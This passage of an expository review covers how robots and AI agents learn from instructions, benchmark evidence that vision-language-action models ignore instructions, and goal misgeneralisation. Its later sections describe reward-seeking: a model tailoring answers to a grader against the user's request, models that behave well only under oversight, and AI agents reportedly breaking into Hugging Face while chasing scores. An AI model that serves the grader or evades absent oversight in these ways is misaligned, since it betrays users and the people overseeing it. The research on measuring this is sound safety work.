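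If the aim is to block a door open, and an object weighs more than five pounds and can be picked up, consider picking it up.

This rule is broader than the instruction because it applies to any heavy object, but also narrower because it excludes light red blocks. When the robot lacked the knowledge for such an explanation, it guessed the missing piece or asked again.

An agent that relies on impasses can miss its own mistakes, as the *AM-Bench* results also illustrate. A robot that knows how to clear a table can put the laptop on the stove without reaching an impasse. Huffman and Laird acknowledged that an agent can lack knowledge without reaching an impasse, for instance when it does a job correctly but inefficiently. Instructo-Soar also accepted instruction only when it had asked for it, so the owner could not interrupt, and it could not handle incorrect knowledge.

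Researchers now call this kind of teaching interactive task learning. Mininger's *Expanding Task Diversity in Explanation-Based Interactive Task Learning* describes a later agent, Rosie, which has run on a tabletop arm and on mobile robots. When told to "discard the soda", Rosie asks what the goal is, and the instructor replies that the soda should be in the garbage. Because the soda appears in both the command and the goal, Rosie lets other objects take its place, but it treats the garbage, which appears only in the goal, as a fixed part of discarding. It then looks for a plan that reaches the goal and asks for the next step only if it cannot find a plan. Afterwards it can discard a newspaper without another lesson.

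Rosie will also put the newspaper in the garbage, even if the owner recycles paper, because it generalises based on the words the instructor happened to use. Mininger assumes an expert instructor who knows the right phrasing, and notes that there may be only one or two correct ways to describe a given idea. Mininger says an ideal agent should let people correct mistakes in what it has learned, but leaves this outside the scope of the project.

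### Learning to learn from a partner

Huffman and Laird programmed their robot to ask questions. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2020) instead designed the training so that an agent would earn more reward by asking, and could learn to ask for that reason. They trained two agents together in a small grid containing two kinds of object. The "principal" knew which kind to collect, and the "assistant" didn't. Both received the same reward, 1 for each correct object and −1 for each wrong one, but the assistant did not see rewards during a game. The agents could not send messages, so the assistant had to learn the target by watching the principal move. They intended for a person to later take the principal's place and teach by moving about, without giving rewards or a set of demonstrations.

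When the principal lost 0.4 points for each move, the pair learned to have the principal move little and the assistant do most of the collecting. The assistant could infer the target from a single step, or even from the principal standing still. The pair averaged 3.6 points, compared with 1.2 for a principal working alone. When each agent could see only the neighbouring cells, the assistant learned to follow the principal until a move revealed the target, and then to collect on its own.

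In a third version, the assistant knew the target in half of the games, and the principal couldn't tell which half. An assistant that didn't know the target moved into the principal's view, which worked somewhat like a question. The principal then approached until it could see the object, and took one more step only if the object was worth collecting. This version had only eight possible games, and the agents were tested on the games they had trained on, so the result shows that such an exchange can arise but not that it carries over to new situations.

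Ten people who knew nothing about the research then played as the principal in a version with fruit, 20 games with an assistant and 20 without. They averaged 4.2 points with the assistant and 3.8 alone, a small but statistically significant gain. Pairs of trained agents averaged 4.6. The assistant inferred the wrong fruit from its human partner in 12% of games, and when those games were excluded, people with an assistant did as well as the pairs of trained agents. Woodward and colleagues think the assistant made these errors because it had adapted to one partner's habits, and they suggest training it with many partners. The assistant can learn only from kinds of behaviour that appeared in its training, whereas Rosie's instructor can explain a task that Rosie's designers never considered.

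### Scores and advice

People can also teach by scoring an agent's actions while it works, which researchers call evaluative feedback. Two well-known methods interpret these scores differently, as Zhang and colleagues explain. TAMER, from 2009, assumes that a score reflects how good an action is in the long run, whatever the agent usually does. The agent learns to predict the scores and chooses the action with the highest prediction. COACH, from 2017, assumes that people score an action against the agent's current habits:

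score ≈ value of this action − average value of what the agent usually does here

Suppose putting the fork on the left is worth 1 and putting it anywhere else is worth 0. For a robot that gets it right 20% of the time, a correct placement is 0.8 better than its average. Once it gets it right 95% of the time, a correct placement is only 0.05 better, and many owners would have stopped saying "good" by then. A COACH agent accounts for this decline in praise, while a TAMER agent would respond to it by lowering its estimate of how good the placement is.

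A trainer's silence is just as ambiguous, because some trainers mostly reward good actions and ignore bad ones, while others do the reverse. In one experiment that Zhang and colleagues describe, researchers changed what people meant by silence by telling them how the agent would interpret it. In tests with simulated feedback, whether these methods settled on good behaviour depended on whether the feedback fitted their assumptions.

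Scores are easy to give, but someone has to watch the agent to give them. Each score, like the rewards and punishments that Turing discussed, also carries little information compared with advice such as "go left".

*Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation* (Watkins, Darrell and colleagues, 2021) presents a way for agents to learn from such advice. The agent first earns rewards for following simple advice, such as a direction. It then builds on this to learn more abstract advice, such as a point to head for or "open the blue door". Next, a coach guides it through a new task. Finally, a second policy learns to imitate the successful attempts without advice, so the agent can do the task without the coach.

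Watkins and colleagues measured feedback in advice units, where each score, piece of advice or demonstrated action counts as one. In a set of simulated mazes, the best kind of advice needed about an eighth as many units as demonstrations and less than a twentieth as many as reinforcement learning with frequent rewards. These totals include the initial practice, which had saved as many units as it used after four new mazes. They acknowledge that the measure does not account for some kinds of feedback taking more effort than others.

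They also tried the method with human coaches, all of them researchers at their university. After 30 minutes of coaching, given by clicking on points in a maze, a simulated four-legged robot did about as well as one that had received roughly 3,000 more units of scripted reward. In *BabyAI*'s grid of rooms, coaching worked slightly worse than demonstrations. Each condition had only two or three runs, so these results are suggestive at most.

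In some tasks, agents given advice also reached a lower best performance than agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. With a million units, ordinary reinforcement learning solved the robot's smaller mazes almost perfectly, while the advised agents stopped improving earlier. Some had never learned the advice properly. If a door is always in front of the agent when the coach says "open the door", the agent can learn to open doors without using the advice.

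### Corrections that robots did not use

The natural way to correct a household robot is to tell it what went wrong. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether current vision-language-action models, or VLAs, can use such corrections. It focuses on whether a robot can follow instructions about how to do a task, such as which end of a carrot to grasp, rather than whether it does the requested task.

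In the tests, a simulated robot arm did short tasks such as putting a carrot on a plate. The researchers collected failed attempts by five publicly available models, three of them general and two designed to follow instructions better. For each failure, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used the video to write a correction of one or two sentences, for instance that the gripper should move further right before closing. The researchers checked 50 corrections by hand and found that all 50 could be carried out and 44 identified the real cause of the failure.

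The robot then tried again from the same starting position. In a plain retry, it received the original instruction, and only the random numbers that influence its movements changed. In a second condition, the numbers stayed the same and the robot received the correction after the instruction. In a third, the correction was reversed, for example from "right" to "left". A robot that used the corrections should do best with the true ones and worst with the reversed ones. The researchers also tried a neutral sentence that just told the robot to follow the instruction and succeed.

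| Models | Failures | Plain retry | Neutral sentence | Correction | Reversed correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 390 | 28.2% | 26.2% | 12.8% | 11.8% |
| Designed to follow instructions better | 294 | 11.2% | 11.2% | 6.8% | 3.4% |
| Retrained on the original instructions | 1,046 | 13.1% | 6.3% | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| Retrained on segment-level instructions | 963 | 14.4% | 11.8% | 12.1% | 9.6% |

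With the general models, a correct explanation of the mistake recovered less than half as many failures as trying again, and hardly more than the opposite advice. The new random numbers don't explain the retry's advantage. When Park and colleagues gave the corrections the same new numbers, all five models together recovered 10.8% of failures, compared with 20.9% for the retry. The longer instruction doesn't explain it either, since the neutral sentence did little harm to these models.

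Corrections during the task didn't help either. When a smaller model monitored the robot and gave a correction each time it detected a failure, the general models' success rate went from 69.4% to 68.2%. When the smaller model gave an instruction for each step, the rate fell to 56.5%. Some of those instructions may have been wrong, so this test is less informative than the one with checked corrections.

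Park and colleagues suspected that the training data was the cause. Common robot datasets give each recording a single instruction, such as "put the carrot on the plate". The instruction stays the same as the arm reaches, grasps and lifts, so a model can use it to identify the task and then rely on the images. To test this, the researchers took 43,771 recordings and had a language model write a new instruction for each segment, such as one in which the arm moves down over a spoon and closes the gripper around it. They retrained all five models with these instructions added to the originals, and trained control versions on the originals alone.

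This made the robots respond to directions. The researchers compared each robot's path after a correction with its path after the reversed correction, and checked whether the first lay further in the direction specified. It did 53.5% of the time for the original models, 52.7% for the controls and 84.4% for the models with segment-level instructions, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The typical difference between the two paths also grew, from about 0.2 centimetres to 1.7.

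Success did not reliably follow. A robot can move further right when told to and still drop the carrot. Corrections now recovered 12.1% of failures, twice the controls' rate, but still fewer than plain retries and hardly more than the neutral sentence, so much of the improvement may come from the models having become used to longer instructions. Corrections beat retries in only one of the five models, and that difference was not statistically significant.

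Robots can often succeed at these jobs without using the extra instruction, so Park and colleagues built three tests in which the instruction supplied essential information. In one, an invisible barrier blocked one side of the carrot and the instruction identified the open side. Whenever a model put the carrot on the plate, the gripper had passed over the barrier. In the other two, the robot had to grasp a particular end of the carrot or put a spoon on a particular half of a towel, and even the retrained models did no better than chance. Most of the new training sentences mentioned a direction of movement and few mentioned parts of objects, so the models had apparently learned to follow the kinds of correction they had practised.

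The study tested one simulated arm on short tasks, with corrections written by a model. People might give better or vaguer corrections. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a robot built on a language model can be coached the way a language model can.

### Where to keep the lesson

Even a correction that works is of limited use if the owner has to repeat it every day. An agent can keep a lesson in its context (the information it is working from in the current task), in stored notes, or in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

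Teaching in context is the quickest, since the agent can use a sentence as soon as it receives it, but the lesson is lost when the context is cleared. Woodward's assistant, for example, starts each game with an empty memory and has to work out the right fruit again. A requirement can also drop out of the model's context during a long task, so Huang and colleagues advise harness developers to make sure that requirements stay available. The robot corrections were also given in context, and they had little useful effect even while they were there.

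Notes can last as long as the owner wants. Rosie keeps a general description of "discard" in long-term memory, along with rules for applying it. An agent based on a language model can similarly keep notes in a text file, which its harness puts back into the context when needed. The owner can read and change these notes. But for a note to work, the agent has to write down the right lesson, find it at the right moment and act on it. If each step works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the lesson takes effect about 73% of the time.

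Advice distillation stores lessons in the agent's weights, so the agent doesn't have to look them up. But this requires further training, which can make the agent worse at things it could already do. SIMA 2 lost some of its ability in mathematics and science as it learned to play games, and Poolside found that later reinforcement learning made its models worse at following standing instructions. Removing a single lesson from a network is also hard, and if many households share one network, one family's preferences could affect how the agent behaves for the others.

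The experiments give little evidence of how long lessons last in practice. Woodward and colleagues tested their assistant within the same ten-step game, Watkins and colleagues tested their agents at the end of training, and Park and colleagues had robots repeat the scene they had just failed. Measuring retention would require testing the agents again after weeks of other tasks and further training.

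Until then, the choice has to depend mainly on the kind of lesson. "She doesn't drink" is a fact about one guest, which the owner may need to correct, so it belongs in a note. Picking up a wine glass without tipping it is a matter of movement, and the robot models made so little use of sentences about movement that this lesson probably has to go into the weights.

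## Testing whether the agent follows the instruction or repeats its training

People cannot read what an agent has learned directly from its weights, so they have to infer it from its behaviour. Success on familiar tasks is poor evidence, since a robot that recognises the kitchen but ignores the instruction may still fetch the right thing every time.

Much of the evidence on this problem comes from LIBERO, a set of 40 tasks for a simulated robot arm. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 79 papers included LIBERO results in March 2026 alone. The tasks form four groups of ten. In three groups, Spatial, Object and Long, nearly every scene is used for only one task. In the fourth, Goal, all ten tasks share one scene, so the robot needs the instruction to know whether to turn on the stove or put the bowl on the cabinet.

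Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, measure how far a scene leaves the task open. If every task has the same number of demonstrations, their measure, scene entropy, is

average over tasks of log₂(number of tasks that share the scene)

A scene with one task contributes 0 bits, and a scene with ten contributes 3.3. LIBERO has 0.88 bits, of which 0.83 come from the Goal group. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) blame one-task scenes for teaching robots to ignore instructions, since a robot gains little from reading an instruction when the scene already reveals the task.

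Jiang and colleagues also built a small network, with about 90 million parameters, that received each task's number instead of the words. Trained separately on each of the four groups of tasks, it came within one percentage point of the best published result in three of them. A model can therefore score high on LIBERO without understanding language, though Jiang and colleagues point out that a high-scoring model may still understand it.

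### Removing the instruction

The simplest test is to delete the instruction and measure how often the agent still succeeds. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this with several vision-language-action models, including OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, in *When Vision Overrides Language*. Lian and colleagues trained a separate model that never saw an instruction. The table gives success rates with and without instructions.

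| LIBERO group | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | Lian and colleagues' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.6% → 83.2% | 98.8% → 68.2% | 97.8% → 90.2% |
| Object | 98.4% → 98.2% | 98.2% → 56.6% | 98.8% → 99.6% |
| Long | 94.5% → 85.0% | 92.4% → 71.6% | 92.0% → 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.9% → 10.0% | 98.0% → 10.2% | 97.4% → 9.8% |
| Average | 97.1% → 69.1% | 96.9% → 51.7% | 96.5% → 71.4% |

In the Goal group, all three scored near 10%, the score a robot would get by doing the same one of the ten tasks every time.

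When a model is given an empty instruction, its success rate may fall because it relied on language or because the input is unfamiliar. The success rate of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, fell from 94.2% to 18.5%, and the test can't show why. Lian and colleagues' model avoids this problem because it was trained without instructions. On 24 tasks in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, it succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for a model trained with instructions. This comparison measures how much of the score a model can achieve from images alone, but it doesn't prove that the model trained with instructions ignores them.

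The result is very different when the training scenes don't determine the task. *RoboFollow* has 75 training tasks in only six kinds of scene, and its scene entropy is 3.78 bits. Guo and colleagues scored whether a robot chose the right object, place or action separately from whether it carried the action out. On familiar tasks, π0.5 averaged 92% for choosing correctly with instructions and 15% without.

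### Keeping the scene and changing the request

A new request is a better test than an empty one because the robot still receives an ordinary sentence. Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF, which pairs familiar LIBERO scenes with 50 new, feasible tasks. Some involve an object that was only part of the background in training. When given the new task, π0.5 did it 13.2% of the time and did the scene's old training task 60.9% of the time. For OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 0.4% and 78.6%. Poor motor control can't explain most of these failures, because the robots successfully completed the old task instead.

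A robot whose behaviour changes with the instruction may still be repeating its training. Suppose the household robot learned to fetch a cup from the shelf in one kitchen and a plate from the counter in another. The owner now puts the plate on the windowsill of the first kitchen and asks for it. The robot will go to the shelf if it repeats what it learned in that kitchen, or to the counter if it has linked the word "plate" to that place. It will go to the windowsill only if it looks for the plate.

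Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, found both kinds of mistake. They tested six models on five LIBERO tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed. When they requested a different object in the same scene, three models, including OpenVLA-OFT, went to the location from the scene's old task. π0, π0.5 and a third related model mostly went to where the requested object had stood in its own training scene. The researchers also swapped the positions of the requested object and another object without changing the instruction. π0.5 reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts, and the other five models almost never did.

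Zhang and colleagues then examined the two routes by which the instruction influences π0.5's movements. In one, the words help pick out the named object in the image, and the part of the network that produces movements uses the result. In the other, the words affect the movements directly. By a stricter count, the unaltered model reached the moved object 29 times in 200. Blocking the image route reduced this to zero, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64. So π0.5 could often locate the moved object, but the direct route steered the arm back to the old place. In the original scenes, the model without the direct route still reached the object 199 times in 200, because both routes led to the same spot.

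The timing of an instruction also matters. *DeRail* (2026) describes tests in which the instruction changed after the arm had started to move. In LIBERO's Goal group, π0.5 completed the new task 90.0% of the time if the change came after 10 steps, but 34.4% if it came after 25. Once the gripper is close to a bowl, the demonstrations nearly always continue with grasping the bowl, so a model can guess the next action from the image alone. Part of the drop may be due to awkward starting positions, since no demonstration of turning on the stove begins with the gripper around a bowl. But the researchers also trained robots on the instruction "remain still", and these often kept moving when they received it halfway through a task, so an owner could not rely on them to stop when told.

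### Removing the old task's object

A robot that fails at a new task may be unable to do it, or the old task may be distracting it. To separate these explanations, Fang and colleagues took one group of LIBERO-CF tasks and removed from each scene the object that the robot had learned to handle, without changing the instructions.

| Model | Success with the old object present | Success with it removed |
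|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| π0 | 34.4% | 51.1% |
| π0.5 | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| Average | 20.0% | 40.0% |

π0.5 could evidently do more than half of these tasks, and in many of its failures the familiar object had drawn it away. Some of the gain might have another cause, because taking anything off a table leaves fewer obstacles and fewer wrong objects to pick up. Removing an unrelated object instead would show how large that effect is. The 60% of attempts that still failed are harder to interpret. They could reflect missing skills, or a habit of reaching for the old place even when it is empty.

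### New combinations and unrequested results

A robot that always lays out plates, cups and forks would pass a test that asks for cups and checks only for cups. Volovikova and colleagues prevent this in their crafting-game tests by failing any attempt that includes an unrequested achievement.

Volovikova and colleagues' agent follows plans that a language model writes for each instruction. After two rounds of training, it succeeded in 21% of the combined tasks it had practised, such as crafting a furnace and then collecting wood. Rewording the instructions barely changed this (20%), but on new combinations of familiar goals, success fell to between 12% and 17%. An agent trained on plans written by people succeeded in 43% of the practised combinations and about 22% of the new ones. Volovikova and colleagues attribute their agent's smaller drop to practice with several plans for each instruction.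 Agents trained on the instructions alone succeeded in only 8% of the practised combinations.

*RoboFollow* measures the effects of new layouts and new wording separately. When the objects swapped positions but the instruction stayed the same, π0.5's average score for choosing correctly fell from 92% to 56%. The score was 39% with familiar layouts and new combinations of familiar words, and 36% with both changes. π0 did almost perfectly on familiar tasks about spatial relations, such as taking the object to the left of another, but scored zero on them after the swap. So a robot trained on scenes that force it to read the instruction may still learn a separate movement for each whole sentence rather than what the words mean.

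A fifth of the *RoboFollow* score depends on finishing properly, and a robot loses credit if it goes on to do unrelated things. Scoring choice and execution separately also protects against the opposite error, where a strict test fails a robot that understood the request but dropped the cup.

### Amplifying the instruction

If the instruction pushes the arm in the right direction but too weakly, one remedy is to enlarge the push. Fang and colleagues call their version counterfactual action guidance. The system predicts a movement with the instruction and another without it, and combines them:

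a = a_without + ω (a_with − a_without)

At ω = 1 the robot behaves as usual. Suppose that with no instruction the arm moves 10 millimetres left, towards the cup, and that when told to bring the plate it moves 4 millimetres left. The instruction has shifted the movement 6 millimetres to the right, but the arm still moves towards the cup. At ω = 3 the shift triples to 18 millimetres, so the arm moves 8 millimetres right, towards the plate.

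The movement without an instruction can come from the same model with the text left out, or from a second model trained on images alone. On LIBERO-CF, the first version raised π0.5's success at the new tasks from 13.2% to 16.8%, and the second raised it to 21.7%. Completion of the old tasks fell further, from 60.9% to 43.5% with the first version and 36.2% with the second, so in many attempts the robot stopped doing the old task but still failed at the new one. On a real arm, the second version raised success by an average of 17.2 percentage points. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that guidance can't supply a skill the model lacks, and found that setting ω too high made movements less accurate.

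Zhang and colleagues tested the first version independently and found a larger drop in success on the original LIBERO tasks, from 96.7% to 87.7%. Amplifying the whole instruction also strengthens any link between a word and the place where the object stood during training. In one task, π0.5 reached a moved can of soup in 21 of 50 attempts without guidance, but in only 5 with it. Most of the time, the gripper closed on the butter, which now stood where the soup used to be.

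Their own method strengthens the route through the image and suppresses the direct one. It raised success from 16.6% to 40.8% on the tasks with swapped objects and lowered it by only 1.5 points on the original tasks. But it did about as well as ordinary guidance on the three groups of LIBERO-CF tasks where they compared the methods, with 18.2% success against 17.9%.

### Training the instruction to matter

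LangForce changes the training instead. Alongside the usual imitation loss, it adds a term to be made as large as possible:

log π(a | v, ℓ) − log p(a | v) = log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v)

Here v is the image, ℓ the instruction and a the action. The left side compares the action's probability with and without the instruction. By Bayes' rule this equals the right side, which measures how much easier the instruction is to guess after seeing the action. If people ask for cups and plates equally often in the blue kitchen, the image alone gives each request a probability of 1/2. A movement that reveals the request raises its probability to 1, so the term is log 2, or about 0.69. If the movement suits both requests equally well, the probability stays at 1/2 and the term is 0.

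The method has no effect when the scene alone already determines the request, because both probabilities on the right of the formula are then 1 and the term is zero whatever the robot does. Lian and colleagues regard collecting more ambiguous scenes as the fundamental solution, and offer their method as a way to get more from existing recordings.

LangForce raised success from 47.8% to 52.6% in RoboCasa, and from 55.2% to 66.5% in a simulation unlike the training scenes. Neither test includes a new task in an old scene, so better handling of objects might explain part of the gain. A test with a real arm and four vegetables is more relevant, because all four had been targets in the same scene. Success in that test rose from 71 to 97 of 120 attempts. But when Guo and colleagues tried LangForce and a form of guidance on *RoboFollow*, neither closed the gap between familiar and changed tasks.

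The largest gains so far come from world action models, which predict how the scene will look as well as what the robot should do. In *Beyond Linear Decodability* (November 2026), Ji, Chen and colleagues compared such a model before and after training that made it follow instructions. They trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which object the instruction referred to. The classifier was right 51.5% of the time before the training, barely better than guessing, and 77.5% afterward.

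They then trained the model for this kind of readability. For each recorded image, they wrote alternative instructions and marked the object each one referred to. They added small classifiers to find the marked object, and trained the whole model to improve the classifiers' accuracy. This required no demonstrations of the alternative tasks. They removed the classifiers after training. The table compares the results with those of guidance.

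| Model | Remedy | New task done | Old task done | Original LIBERO tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | None | 13.2% | 60.9% | 96.7% |
| π0.5 | Guidance, same model | 16.8% | 43.5% | 87.7% |
| InternW0-Δ | None | 23.5% | 60.5% | 96.0% |
| InternW0-Δ | Target marking | 74.6% | 12.3% | 96.8% |
| OpenWAM | None | 5.1% | 80.9% | 94.0% |
| OpenWAM | Target marking | 65.1% | 11.4% | 89.2% |
| LingBot-VA | None | 12.3% | 48.1% | 89.0% |
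| LingBot-VA | Target marking | 29.8% | 28.9% | 88.2% |

The comparison favors target marking, because most of the test scenes had supplied marked images for training. When Ji and colleagues left all marked images from some scenes out of training, InternW0-Δ still succeeded 67.7% of the time in those scenes, and OpenWAM 49.6%. They also trained a real robot to press a red button, then asked it to press the green or blue one. Without target marking, two of the models never pressed the correct button and the third did so in 4 of 10 trials. With target marking, all three succeeded every time.

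Ji and colleagues attribute the failures to competition between two signals inside the model, one for the habitual target and one for the requested target. To test this, they multiplied the signal for the requested target without further training. OpenWAM's success on a set of picking tasks rose from 3.8% to 53.0%, so the model already encoded the request, but too weakly to override the habit.

### Goal misgeneralisation

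Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the best-known case, in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in the platform game CoinRun. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still got past the obstacles but ignored the coin and went to the end. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a related experiment, in which agents had to open chests with keys. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When keys outnumbered chests, the agents collected all the keys anyway.

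The reward in these experiments was correct, unlike in specification gaming. The coin agent earned reward only for the coin, but in training "get the coin" and "get to the end" led to the same behaviour. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that if a training environment doesn't distinguish the intended goal from a substantially different one, a large class of training methods may produce an agent that pursues the other goal elsewhere. The theorem doesn't establish how often this will happen.

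A robot that repeats its training fits the definition only if it is pursuing the wrong goal. Suppose the owner asks for a plate. A robot that follows the familiar cup wherever the owner puts it is pursuing the wrong goal. A robot that closes its gripper where the cup used to be is only repeating a movement, and may achieve nothing. Most of the models in Zhang and colleagues' tests behaved more like the second robot. The first is more dangerous because it will work around obstacles to get something nobody asked for.

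### Predicting the goal from the training

Tests reveal a wrong goal only in situations that somebody thinks to try. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, May 2026) presents a way to predict an agent's goals from the sequence of tasks it trained on. The agents moved through small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some trained on one object and others on two in succession. The researchers then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, often ones it had never seen, and recorded which it reached first. They tested 276 pairs of objects, with 100 attempts per pair.

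In 90% of the pairs held back for checking, a single score for each object, like a chess rating, was enough to predict which of the two an agent would choose more often. Shape affected the choices more than colour did. Goals from the first stage of training persisted through the second, even when the second stage no longer rewarded them.

The prediction method, latent policy gradients, gives each colour and shape a value and adds them to get an object's value, V. In a maze with one object, the predicted probability that the agent goes to it is

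e^V / (1 + e^V)

The method then simulates training by updating these few values instead of the agent's 4.8 million parameters. Each stage raises the value of the rewarded object to a fixed level and divides the increase among that object's features.

For example, if the fixed level is 4 and all features learn equally fast, training on a black diamond gives black and diamond a value of 2 each. The second stage rewards a red diamond, which already has a value of 2 because of its shape. Only 2 more are needed to reach 4, so red and diamond gain 1 each.

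| Feature | After the black diamond | After the red diamond | If trained on the red diamond only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Diamond | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The agent should now prefer a black ring to a red one, although its latest training rewarded a red object and never a black one. The agent had already assigned most of the value to the familiar shape, so it assigned little to the new colour.

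In the full method, agents learn some features faster than others, and training on one feature can affect the value of another. Brown and Young fitted 57 numbers to describe this for all 298 agents. Numbers fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the choices of agents with two. But a simplified version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so the method doesn't yet capture much of the effect of order.

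Brown and Young eventually want to understand advanced AI systems, whose training also has several stages. Their method is far from ready for that. It has worked with one type of network in one type of maze, and someone first had to list the features that might matter. It also needs observed choices from many similar agents to fit its parameters, whereas a developer of a large model may train only a few.

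### From robots to language-model agents

The robots failed mainly because robot datasets often contain only one request per scene. This problem should be weaker in language models, because instruction tuning presents many requests for similar text, which gives a model more reason to use the request. Later training on agentic tasks could bring the problem back. If every software project in training comes with a request to repair a fault, an agent may learn to start repairing whenever it sees a failing test. The equivalent of LIBERO-CF would be to give the agent the same project, ask only for an explanation of the fault, and count any edit to the code as repeating its training.

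*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test with GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model. The model had to reach a goal square in a grid it received as text. Mirroring or rotating the grid made no significant difference, so the agent was not relying on moving in one particular direction. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and succeeded every time.

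The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless, but the agent still picked up the key in 17% of attempts. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent collected the key 67.3% of the time, whereas an agent with no preference would take that path about half the time. The trained agent reached the goal 71.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% in the same grid without the key.

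The model probably has this habit because keys in stories and games are usually worth collecting, though Arghal and colleagues did not trace it to the model's training. The effect was modest, and stronger models may not show it. Still, it suggests that a language-model agent's old associations can come from text as well as from practice at the task, which makes them harder to list in advance than the scenes in a robot dataset.

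The robot tests therefore apply to software agents better than the robot scores do. In a software task, developers can delete a request, change it, remove a tempting object or count unrequested results as easily as in a kitchen. Success in unfamiliar surroundings, such as SIMA 2's in games it had not trained on, can replace these tests only if the agent is given different requests from the same starting point. Even an agent that passes all of these tests might be reward-seeking, and follow instructions only because it expects the grader to reward that.

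## Testing whether the agent serves the instructor or the grader

Suppose a camera above the dining table scores every table a household robot lays in training. One robot lays the table well because the owner asked, and another because it expects a high score. As long as the camera gives high scores for what the owner asked for, the two robots behave alike, so nobody can tell them apart by watching. Their behavior will differ if the camera fails, or if they learn that it covers only half the table, since the second robot then has no reason to lay the other half properly.

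That robot is reward-seeking, which means that its beliefs about what the grader rewards determine its behaviour. The grader is whatever scores the agent's work, whether a script, a reward model or a person. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) treats reward-seeking as a matter of degree that can vary with the setting. In ordinary chat, a language model might go by what users tend to like, but in coding tasks that resemble its training, it might think about graders. The paper's definition covers both a model that values a high score for its own sake and one that wants it for another purpose, such as avoiding retraining.

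People often confuse reward-seeking with specification gaming, or reward hacking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates the two with four cases:

| | Behaves as intended | Exploits a flaw in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons about the grader | Could write the expected test answers into its code, but decides that a grader would catch this | Writes in the answers because it expects a higher score |
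| Does not reason about the grader | Simply solves the coding problem | The racing boat that spun in circles collecting power-ups |

The case at the top left is the hardest to detect, because the model behaves correctly but for the wrong reason. Meinke argues that such models behave well under oversight but badly once they predict that graders are absent or easy to fool. Meinke's example is the 2026 incident in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Training had surely never rewarded that break-in, so Meinke thinks the agents worked it out themselves while pursuing a high score.

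A reward-seeking agent might still behave well when it sees no grader, by doing what it thinks a good grader would reward. But its good behaviour would then depend on its idea of a good grader.

### Why reading the agent's reasoning is not enough

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and some of that reasoning is about graders. In one test, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. A version of OpenAI's o3 wrote in its reasoning that it should give an even number, and answered 4.

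However, written reasoning leaves out much of a model's attention to the grader. On tasks designed to bring out reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of o3 reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so some of those actions must have come without any mention of a grader. They also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor that reads the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading.

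A model may also discuss the grader at length and then do what it would have done anyway. The researchers therefore tried to change what the model believed about the grader, to see whether it would act differently.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Their test starts from two identical copies of a model and runs as follows:

1. The researchers describe a fictional world in which the grader rewards one behaviour and another party, such as the model's users, prefers the opposite.
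2. A language model expands the description into thousands of documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers.
3. One copy trains on these documents by predicting the next word, as in pretraining.
4. The other copy trains on documents about a world where the two preferences are swapped.
5. Both copies attempt the same tasks, and the researchers compare how often each shows the behaviour.

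In most of the experiments, the behaviour was a harmless matter of coding style. For instance, a programmer can build a list in Python with a loop or with a compact expression called a list comprehension. If R is the share of answers that use comprehensions, the measure is

gap = R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions)

A model that uses comprehensions 70% of the time in the first world and 30% in the second has a gap of +40 points, which means it follows the grader. A negative gap means the model follows users. A gap of zero could mean that the model ignores both or gives them equal weight.

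The researchers train the belief about the grader's preference into the model, so that the model takes it to be true and nothing in the prompt arouses suspicion. Stating the preference in the prompt would take much less work, but the beliefs are false and often absurd, such as that OpenAI's leadership insists on loops, and a model that read one in a prompt would probably not believe it. A capable model may also recognise the prompt as a test. One model's answer looked loyal to users, but it had reasoned that it should side with them because graders would reward that. Another took the stated grader preference for a trap. The researchers picked these transcripts by hand, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

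The documents describe only what each party prefers. If they described AI models using comprehensions, a copy might imitate those models, and we could learn nothing about graders from the gap.

The experiments include a second party because early versions, which changed beliefs about one party at a time, failed. The researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European law required comprehensions. The model started writing comprehensions because it concluded that the leadership would want to comply with the law. Similarly, a model might infer that users share a grader's preference, and follow it for the users' sake. Documents stating that users want the opposite rule out this explanation.

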